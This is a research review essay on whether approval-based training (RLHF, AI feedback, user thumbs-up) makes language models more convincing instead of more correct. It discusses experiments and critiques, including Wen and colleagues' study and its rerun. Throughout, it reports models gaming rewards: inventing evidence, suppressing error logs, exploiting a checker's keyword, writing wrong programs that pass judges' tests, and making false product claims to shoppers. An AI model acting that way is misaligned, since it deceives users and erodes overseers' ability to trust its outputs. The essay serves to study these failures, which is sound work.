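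The model must also be capable of getting the answer right. This kind of training makes some of the model's existing answers more likely, so if every answer it writes is wrong, it never receives the extra reward for a correct one. It can then raise its approval only by making its errors harder to catch. Suppose half its errors are blatant and half are subtle, and the judge catches 90% of the blatant ones and 30% of the subtle ones. She then catches 60% of errors overall (d = 0.6). If the model learns to replace its blatant errors with subtle ones, d falls to 0.3 and her false positive rate rises from 40% to 70%, even though she is as careful as before.

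Experiments can test this explanation. If it is right, training should make answers more persuasive instead of more accurate when judges catch few errors or the task is too hard for the model. Accuracy should improve when judges can spot errors and the model can learn the task.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give a reason to be less pessimistic about inattentive judges. They analyse a widely used training algorithm in which a judge marks each answer right or wrong and sometimes makes mistakes. If p is the share of wrong answers, it changes over time as

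dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the speed of training, σ is the spread of the rewards, and J is the judge's true positive rate minus her false positive rate. In the invented model, J equals d. Wrong answers die out whenever J is above zero, so a poor judge slows learning without changing where it ends. Starting from half wrong answers, training with d = 0.1 takes only about two and a half to three times as long as with d = 0.6. Rad and colleagues trained a small language model to write Python programs with deliberately corrupted rewards, and it improved or deteriorated according to the sign of J.

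Real tests that are too lenient but still informative can also be harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that training on such tests did not make wrong programs more common, although in one run nearly half of the reward that looked undeserved went to programs with real bugs.

But the equation assumes that the judge's mistakes are random among right answers and among wrong ones. A judge who falls for polish makes mistakes that the model can learn to cause. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested such mistakes on sums with decimals, using an automatic checker altered to accept any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it, received full reward whether or not the sum was right, and stopped improving at a mediocre level. When the word was "python", the model learned to write something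 that looked like a program and make up its output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. In contrast, moderate random errors only delayed learning.

The damage did not depend on the checker's initial false positive rate. Accuracy could collapse even when that rate was very low, because the model soon made the rare error common. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty automatic judges and concluded that whether a model can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. A model can write confidently whenever confidence is rewarded, so it can probably exploit people's tendency to favor confident answers too. However, people are harder to fool than a checker that looks for one word, and they may notice when every answer starts to sound the same.

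The invented judge also approves every convincing correct answer, which is unrealistic when the correct answer contradicts what her field believes. Suppose she rejects such an answer with probability e. Being correct then adds (1 − e) − (1 − d), or d − e, to the expected reward. When accepted opinion is wrong, d will be low because she will seldom catch the error in the orthodox answer, and e will be high because she will often reject the correct one. If d is 0.1 and e is 0.6, being correct lowers the expected reward by 0.5. J is then negative, and Rad and colleagues' equation predicts that the wrong answer will displace the correct one. More training on such questions would make the model more orthodox and less accurate. Lowering e would fix this, for instance by giving judges arguments that they can check for themselves.

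### Evaluators who see only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) derives the problem from what an evaluator can observe, whereas the invented model takes the judge's blind spots as given. In the paper's examples, an AI agent installs software while the evaluator sees only a log. She considers what could have produced the log and averages the values of those possibilities, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Ordinary RLHF trains the agent to maximise this apparent value rather than the true value of its work to her.

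For any piece of work, the evaluator's overestimation is the amount by which apparent value exceeds true value, or zero if it doesn't. Her underestimation is the amount by which true value exceeds apparent value, or zero. Lang and colleagues use these to define two failures, each relative to a reference agent:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the evaluator overestimates the agent more on average, and its average apparent value is higher.
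- **Overjustification:** the evaluator underestimates the agent less on average, but its average true value is lower.

Overjustification is the less obvious of the two because it leaves the evaluator better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser proving how much work got done last week. The adviser learns a lot about last week, but they have no time left to plan the next one.

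Their theorem compares the agent with the highest true value to the agent with the highest apparent value. If neither agent is best by both measures, the one with the highest apparent value must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the one with the highest true value. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log. It also assumes that the evaluator chooses between logs according to the preference formula for reward models, with apparent values as the scores, and that the developer has unlimited comparisons to learn from.

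An agent's apparent value minus its true value equals its overestimation minus its underestimation. The best-looking agent has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly best agent, so this difference is larger for the best-looking agent. It must therefore have higher overestimation, lower underestimation, or both.

In one example, the agent has installed a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point, and can try to install a further package called CUDA. Success brings the total to 11 and failure brings it to −4. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failed installation leaves the same log as no attempt. Suppose the evaluator considers a hidden failure 5 points worse, so its true value is −9. When she sees a log that doesn't mention CUDA, she thinks there is a 20% chance that it conceals a failure, so she values the outcome at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9) = −1. She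 values an openly reported failure at −4, so the agent scores higher by hiding it.

This evaluator knows that agents sometimes hide failures and takes that into account. With these numbers, RLHF still rewards hiding until her suspicion reaches 50%. In general, the threshold is 5/(5 + r), where r is the penalty for hiding, provided the installation is likely enough to succeed to be worth attempting. In simulations, the trained agent switched to honest logging at exactly this threshold.

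An evaluator can also be too suspicious. For example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, so silence could mean success or no attempt. If the evaluator is too doubtful, the agent learns to produce a long log that she would rather not read. Padding a written argument with routine detail to reassure a doubtful reader would be similarly wasteful.

Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't calculate like this, and the theorem doesn't quantify the effect. If the evaluator knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly, apparent and true value would agree on average, so the failure depends on her beliefs being out of date or mistaken. An expert reading a proof can in principle see all of it, unlike someone with an incomplete log, but the steps she has no time to read are as hidden from her as a suppressed error message. The comparison works less well for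 a step she reads and misunderstands.

When answers are either right or wrong and the judge always reaches a firm verdict, overestimating an answer means accepting a wrong one (a false positive), and underestimating an answer means rejecting a correct one. If approval rises while accuracy stays the same, the judge must be accepting more wrong answers, rejecting fewer correct ones, or both. Rejecting fewer correct answers is an improvement, and developers hope for it when they train a model to explain itself better. A rise in approval alone therefore can't establish unintended sophistry, in which training accidentally makes a model better at convincing judges of wrong answers. An experiment also has to measure the false positive rate.

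### Two ways a sign can lose value

Training on approval can make a sign of a good answer less reliable by rewarding the sign itself. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. Suppose informative answers tend to be long, and the reward model learns to favour length. Training then produces longer answers that contain no more information.

A sign of quality can also lose value because it becomes easy for everyone to produce, as happened with tailored proposals on Freelancer.com. This can happen even if a model is never rewarded for persuasion, since it can pick up a field's conventions just by learning to predict text.

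Developers can reduce selection for convincing but incorrect answers by giving raters more time or better tools, as OpenAI did when it added white lines to a robot simulation to help raters judge depth, or by rewarding checked results instead of approval. But these changes don't make polished writing hard to produce again. Even a model whose developers rewarded only formally verified proofs could help someone write a polished paper defending an unsound theory.

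Neither process requires an intention to deceive. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, whatever the reason for the score, and the model need not represent that an answer is wrong or that anyone will judge it. Lang and colleagues use a definition of deception that does not require intent: systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Likewise, someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up a mistaken proof may believe the proof is correct.

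Researchers can isolate the effect of selecting for approval by comparing the same model's answers to the same questions before and after approval training, since both versions can produce fluent text easily. Comparing papers written before and after chatbots became common would mix that effect with the effect of fluent text becoming easier to produce.

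## Has ordinary RLHF been shown to make wrong answers more convincing?

The most direct evidence comes from a single experiment with human judges, which Wen and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025. They trained small language models to win approval, and the judges accepted many more wrong answers after training than before. In December 2025, three other researchers who had examined the experiment's code reported a problem with one of its two tasks, answering questions about a long text. The models received only a small part of the text during training. This undermines some of the experiment's conclusions but not others.

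### How the experiment worked

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a public collection whose passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answer to each question. Wen and colleagues kept two of the four answers to each question, the correct one and the wrong one with the most votes. The model had to choose one and argue for it.

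The second task was programming. Its problems came from APPS, a collection with an average of 34 automatic tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

Wen and colleagues started with two models of about seven billion parameters each. They first trained Llama 2 to imitate 531 existing answers with arguments for the reading task, and DeepSeek-Coder to imitate the solutions supplied with APPS for the programming task. They then trained both models with reinforcement learning and compared each model before and after this step.

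The researchers trained two reading models, each with its own reward model. One reward model had learned from verdicts that people gave without a time limit on arguments about QuALITY questions. The other, a general reward model, had learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two chatbots and pick the better answer.

There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers looked at how people check programs. In a pilot study, judges mostly wrote simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The researchers therefore rewarded the programming model when its program passed the two easiest APPS tests. Passing these tests correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63), and more strongly than true correctness did (0.49). But this training used no human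 ratings, so the version that used Chatbot Arena's preferences is the closest of the three to ordinary RLHF.

For the reading task, 35 people hired through the freelancing site Upwork had three minutes per question. They could see the whole passage, but three minutes is too short to read 5,000 tokens carefully. For the programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. Wen and colleagues had originally hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task. After a trial round they dismissed those who did badly, including some who agreed with every argument the model produced, so the remaining judges were probably more careful than average. Judges earned more for correct verdicts, never saw the same question twice and did not know which version of the model had produced an answer.

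Each judge rated their confidence that the output was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Only ratings above 50% counted as approval, so an unsure judge who chose 50% counted as rejecting the output.

### What the judges accepted

| | Reading, reward from QuALITY verdicts | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Judges' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
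| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Judges whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |

Correctness barely changed. With Chatbot Arena's reward, it fell from about 52% to about 50%, on questions where guessing gets 50%. After the model was trained on the QuALITY verdicts, the judges were wrong more than half the time.

Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only from questions that both versions of a model got wrong. Otherwise, judges could have missed a larger share of errors after training simply because the easy mistakes had been fixed, even if the model's arguments had become no more persuasive. But this restriction leaves a small sample. Of the 250 questions in each task, the researchers chose 100 that both versions got right and 100 that both got wrong, so the false positive rates come mainly from about 100 questions. If each output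 had one judge, each rate could be off by about ten points either way. The increases are larger than that, but a rise of 18 points could easily be 10 or 25 if the study were repeated.

The published figures also allow a rough test of whether the judges had become more lenient or worse at telling right from wrong. Approved answers consist of correct ones and wrong ones. Errors consist of wrong answers approved and correct answers rejected. It follows that

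change in wrong answers approved = (change in approval + change in error rate − change in correctness) ÷ 2,

where every term is a share of all answers. For the Chatbot Arena version this is (9.4 + 7.4 + 2) ÷ 2, or 9.4 points, which is the entire rise in approval. The judges approved no more correct answers than before. Mere leniency would have raised that number too, so they had lost discrimination.

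The result for programming is similar if correctness stayed level, since approval and the judges' errors rose by almost the same amount. With the QuALITY verdicts as reward, errors rose by 15.6 points but approval by only 6.0. That can happen only if the judges also rejected more correct answers, roughly five more in every hundred outputs. Arguments for wrong answers had apparently become more convincing, and arguments for right answers less so.

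Wen and colleagues checked some other explanations. A few gullible judges could not account for the result, because most judges' error rates rose, and a statistical test on the individual changes gave p-values of 0.003 for each reading version and 0.049 for programming. The programming result is weak, as one would expect with ten judges. The judges had not reduced their effort either. In the reading task they used the full three minutes for both versions. In programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied.

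The judges also became more confident in their mistakes. In the reading task, more of them were 100% sure that a wrong answer was right. In programming, the increase was mainly in judges who were 75% sure, perhaps because programmers know that difficult code often has hidden bugs. Wen and colleagues advise caution about these numbers because the payment scheme for programming was designed to discourage judges from answering "unsure".

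Finally, the researchers trained control models with actual correctness as the reward and had people judge them on 160 of the questions. These models did become more accurate, and the false positive rate rose far less. This shows that reinforcement learning does not always produce the effect. The control is less informative about the cause, at least for the reading task, because the reward depended only on the chosen answer, not the argument for it. The arguments were often unconvincing and left judges unsure. A more informative control would have rewarded good arguments and given the reward model the means to check them.

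### How the wrong answers changed

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence. Before training, this evidence was sometimes nonsensical or supported the other answer, and judges noticed. After training, it was more convincing. On a question about open-access journals, the earlier model argued vaguely that publishers would save money. The trained model supplied passages that named economists and gave estimates in millions and billions of dollars, and the judge accepted the wrong answer because of the statistics.

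The trained model also chose genuine fragments of a passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even a judge who looked them up. It also argued consistently for one answer. In one example, the earlier model argued at length for one answer and then for the other, so the judge could see that something was wrong without knowing which answer was right, while the trained model argued for the wrong answer throughout. The trained model's errors in reasoning about cause and effect were usually harder to see, too.

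For programs, training on the two easiest tests seems to have helped the model pass the tests that people write. The earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a judge tried, while some of the trained model's wrong programs passed all three to five of the judge's tests. In one pair, the judge rejected the earlier model's program, which passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, and approved the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8%.

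The trained model's code was harder to read. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions (small named pieces that each do one job) and more tangled branching. Judges who could not follow the logic had to rely on their own tests, which the programs were likely to pass. The code also contained fewer of the errors that experienced programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. So training made the programs more convincing, even though they were less clear, by making the judges' way of checking less effective.

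### A detector that missed it

Researchers sometimes look for deception in a model's internal activity instead of its output. One tool for this is a probe, a small classifier that reads the activity and tries to tell one kind of output from another. In earlier work at Anthropic, a probe distinguished the bad outputs of a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code whenever a certain trigger appeared. The probe scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. It was built from a single pair of examples, in which an assistant answers yes or no when asked whether it is helpful.

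Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own trained programming model. They strengthened it with a small neural network and reported the best score from many settings, which was not much better than guessing. One plausible reason is that the sleeper agent had two modes, normal and sabotaging, and the earlier probe could detect the switch between them. A model that has learned which programs earn a reward may have no such switch. One probe's failure does not prove this explanation, but it does mean a detector's success against a planted backdoor is poor evidence that it will catch the kind of errors approval training might produce.

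### The missing text

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raised the objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, which ICLR later accepted to its blog post track. They had meant to build on the experiment. They ran the published code for the reading task with Chatbot Arena's reward, and at first the results matched those reported, as the score rose during training and accuracy slipped.

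Then they noticed that their trained models each gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released was also skewed, choosing B for 88.5% of questions. A model that always answers B on two-choice questions will be right about half the time, whatever the passage contains.

Chandna and colleagues traced the habit to truncated passages. The training code cut the input to 482 tokens, about a tenth of an average passage, though Llama 2 could have taken 4,096. They gave GPT-4o each passage in full and as cut, and asked whether the cut version was enough to settle the question. GPT-4o judged it insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. A model that correctly answered every training question with sufficient text and guessed on the others would be right about 56% of the time. Partial clues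 might raise that a little, but a model that started at 52% had almost nothing to gain by reading.

In both reading versions, the reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but none of the passage, so it could not distinguish a real quotation from an invented one. This setup made *d*, the probability that a judge catches an error, close to zero, so the model could raise its score almost only by making its argument sound better.

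Chandna and colleagues complain that the original paper mentions none of this. A table in its appendix does leave the passage out of the QuALITY reward model's inputs. But the table also leaves it out of the inputs of the reading model, which did see part of the passage, so a reader could hardly have inferred the problem. The paper's text describes a "standard RLHF pipeline". The critics argue that any developer who found such cuts in a commercial system would treat them as a serious bug.

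### The rerun and its limits

To see what difference the missing text made, Chandna and colleagues trained a new reading model with Chatbot Arena's preferences as the reward, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Llama 2 could not take in so much text, so they switched to the newer Llama 3.1, with eight billion parameters. They also asked the model to reason before choosing an answer (the original had to choose first and justify afterwards) and rewrote the instructions to both models. The score and accuracy rose together, and accuracy ended above 70%.

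The post gives two starting points for this rise. In its comparison with the original experiment, accuracy rose from 49% before training to 72% after it, whereas the original figures were about 52% and 50%. The appendix describes a rise from 36% to 70% in the accuracy recorded during training. Guessing between two answers would give about 50%, so 36% is too low to be explained by guessing. Probably the new model often ran out of space before it reached a verdict, which the post says was a problem early in the run, and the unfinished answers counted as wrong. The gain from better reading is therefore closer to 23 points than to 34.

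The rerun changed several things at once, so the researchers tried an ablation, an experiment that undoes one change to find out what it contributed. They kept the newer model, the reasoning and the new instructions, but cut the passages again and hid them from the reward model. (The post numbers its changes inconsistently, and a LessWrong commenter asked which combination this was, but the description in the text is clear.) Accuracy stayed near chance, but the score no longer rose while accuracy fell, so Chandna and colleagues say the reward hacking had already disappeared.

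This result suggests that the original pattern was fragile, since a newer model and different instructions were enough to remove it. But it also conflicts with the critics' own summary, which attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing text, even though that text was still missing in the ablation.

Their definition of reward hacking also matters, because unintended sophistry can occur while accuracy stays flat. In the original experiment, accuracy had fallen by only about two points. In the ablation, the score apparently still rose while the model learned almost nothing about the questions. Nobody showed the model's wrong answers to people, so it is unknown whether people would have found them more convincing.

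The new instructions did more than fix bugs. They told the reward model that an automatic check had marked each quotation as either matching the story or unverified, and they told the model in training that unverified quotations would count against it. Inventing quotations was one of the main ways the original model had misled people. If the marks worked as described, the rerun removed much of the reward for inventing them, which could explain part of the difference even with the passages cut.

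The critics also acknowledge that they reran only one of the three versions and did not repeat the human study. Each run took eight high-end processors about three days, and they could do only one run at a time. They did not rerun the version with the QuALITY verdicts, but they see no reason it would avoid the same problem.

Chandna and colleagues inspected the code and data for the programming experiment but did not fully rerun it. The training cut off between 30 and 35% of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. That limit might have rewarded dense code, which would partly explain why the trained model's programs were harder to read. But they write that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults accounted for most of the programming result.

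### The reply

Wen and colleagues replied in a section of the critique's forum version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. On intention, they say that they included flawed supervision by design. They call the experiment a model organism, a term from biology for a simple system used to study a problem that also occurs elsewhere. They had not instructed the model to deceive, given it examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. They argue that a reward with weaknesses does not make the resulting behaviour intentional, because otherwise almost any training on human preferences would count as intentional.

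The researchers hid the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. They defend this as realistic, pointing out that popular training software routinely cuts long inputs. The largest companies may be able to afford training on full texts, but many others cannot.

The first part of the reply is persuasive. Nobody rewarded the model for misleading people, and the judges could search the passage, which gave them a fuller view than the reward model had. The model's tricks worked on people too, so the result is a real finding.

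The argument about realism is weaker. A hurried reader is different from one who has no text. With three minutes per question, the judges were right only about 57 to 59% of the time before training, but ratings from such people contain some information about which answers are true, and a reward model with access to the passage could learn from it. The commenter who asked about the ablation also objects that the original paper contrasted its natural setup with other researchers' artificial ones. The paper did not describe its setup as a model organism, and later papers have cited it as a natural example.

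### What remains of the finding

The missing text helps to explain why the model learned to argue persuasively instead of reading better, but the human measurements are still valid for the models in the experiment. On questions that both versions got wrong, people who didn't know which version they were judging accepted many more of the trained version's answers.

The programming result is the more robust of the two, because the cuts were milder and even the critics doubt that the cuts explain it. But it is also further from RLHF. It shows that a model trained to pass a few easy tests learns to write wrong programs that pass the easy tests people write. A developer could avoid much of this by using more and harder tests.

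It is in doubt whether standard RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing in general. Only one version of the experiment used ordinary human preferences, and when Chandna and colleagues reran it with the full text and a newer model, accuracy rose along with the score. The size of the effect is just as doubtful, since the cuts to the text and the blind reward model probably both made it larger. The 24-point increase in the false positive rate is therefore not a reasonable estimate for a commercial chatbot.

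Hiding the text from the reward model is a more realistic model of RLHF on disputes that raters cannot resolve than of RLHF on reading questions. When the developer already has the document that contains the answer, hiding it from the reward model is a mistake. But for a claim that contradicts accepted opinion in history or medicine, the evidence that would settle it may be in an archive or may require a trial nobody has run. Raters who compare two arguments about such a claim have little besides the arguments to judge by, so a reward model trained on their choices has almost as little information as the one in the experiment.

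Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in systems trained on users' reactions.

### Later tests

Nobody appears to have repeated the human study with the full text restored. Several experiments from 2026 address parts of the question, mostly with language models as judges. These judges are cheap enough to use throughout training and can be given everything the model is given, but their weaknesses may differ from people's.

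*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model with four billion parameters answered school arithmetic problems, judged its own answers and was trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. Zhou made the model answer without writing out its reasoning, which kept accuracy low. The model's approval of its answers rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at about 20%. It accepted 65% of wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards, and about 96% of correct ones at both stages. The likelihood ratio of its approval therefore fell from about 1.5 to 1.07, which made approval almost worthless as evidence that an answer was correct. Like the human judges in Wen and colleagues' study, the model became worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

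The reward caused the gap between approval and accuracy to grow in this experiment. Missing information was not the cause, because the judge could see the whole problem. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, using the same algorithm and data, accuracy rose by three points and the gap did not grow. The wrong answers that had fooled the original judge also fooled models from other developers. A judge told to recompute the answer still accepted 72% of the wrong ones, but only about 1% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the one offered.

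The result also supports the point made by critics of the reading experiment that a model able to do the task has less room to become convincing without being correct. Approval can exceed accuracy by no more than the share of answers that are wrong. When Zhou let the models reason before answering, their accuracy was 76 to 88% at the start of training, and the gap between approval and accuracy after training was 9 to 13 points instead of 74.

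Accuracy can still deteriorate if training continues for long enough. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with a smaller and weaker Gemini model as the judge. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts replace human ones.) The trained model started slightly below the judge's accuracy of about 67% and improved to a peak of about 73%. After that, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts increasingly diverged from the truth. A developer without an answer key would have seen only the rising reward and would not have known when to stop training.

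Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, a second copy of the model that argued each solution was wrong. The judge read both sides before deciding. Accuracy peaked about two points higher and stayed there, and the judge remained about as reliable as it had been at the start. In early runs without a word limit, however, the critic learned to persuade the judge by writing at great length. The researchers had to limit all critiques, including useful ones, to 150 words.

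Few of the later experiments involve people. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 835 Americans to read texts on ten political issues, such as whether to abolish the penny. Some texts came from a model trained to imitate persuasive arguments, and others came from the same model after further training on pairs of arguments in which one had changed people's opinions more than the other. The further training made almost no difference to how far readers changed their views (0.03 standard deviations), whereas the earlier imitation training had added 0.30 standard deviations over a model trained only on conspiracy websites.

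So training on preferences does not automatically make a model more persuasive. But the training in this study used a fixed set of preference pairs, whereas in RLHF the model generates its own arguments and those that score well are reinforced. The study also measured opinions on issues with no established right answer, so it cannot show whether wrong claims became harder to recognise.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of ordinary post-training. It used two publicly available models, Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2, whose developers had released versions from successive stages of training. Three language models from different companies judged the answers, first seeing only the final answer and then the explanation as well. To check that such judges resemble people, the researchers gave 40 mathematics questions to 19 undergraduates. The model judges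 agreed moderately well with the students once both had seen an explanation. The students' accuracy was 84% without explanations and 81% with them.

Zhu and colleagues separately measured how often explanations led the judges to reject wrong answers they had accepted when they saw only the answer. On school arithmetic, the judges rejected 71.7% of these answers when the explanations came from Tulu after it had been trained to imitate good answers. They rejected only 60.2% after the next stage, which trained the model on pairs of preferred and less preferred answers. The researchers suggest that preference training made all the explanations more fluent and so removed cues to the errors.

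That explanation is plausible, but the two stages got different sets of questions wrong, a problem that Wen and colleagues avoided. If the later model had corrected its simplest mistakes, the remaining ones would be harder to catch for reasons unrelated to fluency. Zhu and colleagues reduce this problem by grouping the answers by how well the judges did without an explanation, but wrong answers within a group can still differ in difficulty.

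Their models also became much more accurate, unlike those in the disputed experiment. Tulu's accuracy on school arithmetic rose by 56 points between the first stage and the finished model. Users of the finished model will get far fewer wrong answers, even if they are less likely to notice the ones that remain.

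## What happens when models are rewarded for satisfying or persuading people?

Paid raters and users know different things when they rate an answer, even if both click the same thumbs-up. Developers typically ask paid raters to assess whether answers are helpful and harmless, and can give them time and tools to check them. A user asks because she doesn't know the answer, and she usually reacts to the model's response before she finds out whether it was right. In the invented model of training, her chance *d* of catching an error is low from the start.

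User feedback still attracts developers because, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) explain in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, it costs nothing, keeps arriving after release and tracks the satisfaction that a company wants to sell. But training on it can teach a model which tricks work on which users, because the model has access to the conversation so far and sometimes to a stored memory of earlier ones. A model normally has no information about the paid rater who will score its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general.

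A developer can also reward persuasion directly by asking a listener how strongly he believes a claim before and after the model argues for it, then rewarding the model for the increase. The developer usually chooses the claim in advance, so the model can't increase its reward by switching to a claim with better evidence, only by arguing better or more misleadingly.

### Pleasing a shopper

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to work as shop assistants. A customer has a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, and chooses one of three products or buys nothing. The assistant has a table listing eight features of each product, with some entries unspecified. The customer cannot see the table and has to ask the assistant.

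A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer during training. It talked to the assistants, decided what to buy and chose which of two conversations it preferred. Liang and colleagues call this RLHF, but the feedback came from an AI system, not people.

In *Machine Bullshit*, the same group (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) then tested the trained assistants for honesty. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to the truth. In each of 1,200 shopping scenarios, the group picked the cheapest product and marked the feature the customer wanted as "present", "absent" or "not specified" in the product table. Another model then classified what the assistant had told the customer. The results table gives the share of conversations in which Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature.

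| What the assistant's table said | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

A customer can take "yes, it has 8K" as evidence that the product has 8K, but training weakened that evidence. The assistant went from being 7.4 times as likely to say "yes" about a product with the feature as about one without it to being only 1.4 times as likely. A "no" became rare but was still strong evidence that the feature was missing, because the trained assistant said "no" about 25.8% of products without the feature and only 1.2% of products with it.

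Liang and colleagues conclude that training increased false claims more when the truth was unknown than when it was unfavourable, but this depends on the measure. The odds of a false claim rose about 21-fold when the truth was unknown and 16-fold when it was unfavourable. The share of conversations containing a false claim, however, rose fourfold when the truth was unknown and almost sixfold when it was unfavourable. The unfavourable case is also more serious, because the assistant had access to the correct answer.

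### Statements and beliefs

An assistant that misinforms customers may have become worse at reading the table, or it may have stopped reporting what the table says. To find out which, Liang and colleagues compared the assistant's statements with its answers to multiple-choice questions about the same facts. They took the probability the model gave to "true" as its internal belief, *p*, and recorded its statement to the customer as *y* = 1 for "true" and *y* = 0 for "false". Their Bullshit Index is

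BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ × √(q(1 − q)).

Here μ₁ is the average belief behind statements of "true", μ₀ is the average belief behind statements of "false", σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, q is the share of statements that were "true", and r is the ordinary correlation between belief and statement. The index is near 0 if the model's statements follow its beliefs closely and 1 if they are unrelated to its beliefs. A model that consistently says the opposite of what it believes also scores near 0, because its statements still depend on its beliefs. The sign of r distinguishes it from an honest model.

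Training raised the index from 0.379 to 0.665, which means the correlation fell from about 0.62 to about 0.34. The trained assistants often told customers that a product had a feature even when the assistants' own multiple-choice answers implied that it probably didn't. So the statements had changed more than the beliefs, and Liang and colleagues infer that the model was less committed to reporting the truth, not more confused about it.

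This inference is plausible, but a multiple-choice answer is also an output of the model, not direct evidence of what it believes. Training on sales conversations might change how a model talks to customers but not its quiz answers, because a quiz looks different. Even so, the gap suggests that an easy way to check an answer is to ask the question again in a neutral form, outside the conversation that elicited the pleasing answer.

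Some of the misleading answers used paltering, which means choosing true statements that give a wrong impression, such as praising an investment fund's past returns and leaving out its risks. A customer who checked every sentence of such an answer would find no false statement. Liang and colleagues scored each customer's result as −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable one. Paltering was associated with a result 0.49 lower before training and 0.89 lower after. For claims without evidence, the drop stayed between 0.5 and 0.6.

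These results are weaker than the ones about product features, because people barely agree on what counts as paltering or empty rhetoric. In the group's own studies, agreement on these labels ranged from 0.03 to 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The effect was also smaller outside the shopping conversations, in which four kinds of misleading language rose by 27 to 58%. In 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistant, they rose by 8 to 10%.

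### Waiting for the outcome

Liang and colleagues' remedy, which they call hindsight simulation, is to delay the rating until the customer knows how the purchase turned out. A model simulated the purchase and told the simulated customer whether the product met the requirement. An assistant that had falsely promised 8K then got a poor rating.

Two hundred people recruited online tried assistants trained in the two ways in ten shopping scenarios. They rated the assistant once after deciding what to buy and again after learning whether the product was suitable.

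| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Customer's result (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people were about equally happy with both assistants, although one gave them much worse advice. For the assistant trained on immediate ratings, Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between a person's first rating and how well the purchase turned out, but they did find one for the other assistant.

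Nobody in this study used the original model, so the study cannot show that immediate ratings made the assistant worse. The evidence for that comes from the simulations, in which satisfaction rose during training while customers' results got worse. The simulations also made the problem about as hard as it can be, because the customer had no way to check a claim before rating it. Similarly, the reward model in the disputed reading experiment by Wen and colleagues could not see the text.

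Hindsight works well for televisions because the developer knows what is in the table. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator removes the incentive to mislead, since nothing the assistant says can change what the simulator predicts. But the simulator's errors still affect which advice gets rewarded. If the simulator has learned a mistaken medical consensus, a simulated patient who follows the correct advice will do badly, and training will favour the consensus answer. To reward correct advice that contradicts the consensus, hindsight needs real outcomes, which may take years to arrive.

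### Thumbs up

Williams and colleagues studied the kind of feedback companies collect, a thumbs up or down on a single conversation. They started with a version of Llama 3 that already had safety training. In each round they gathered conversations, picked out those with the best and worst feedback, and trained the model to produce more like the best and fewer like the worst. As in the shopping experiments, other language models played the users.

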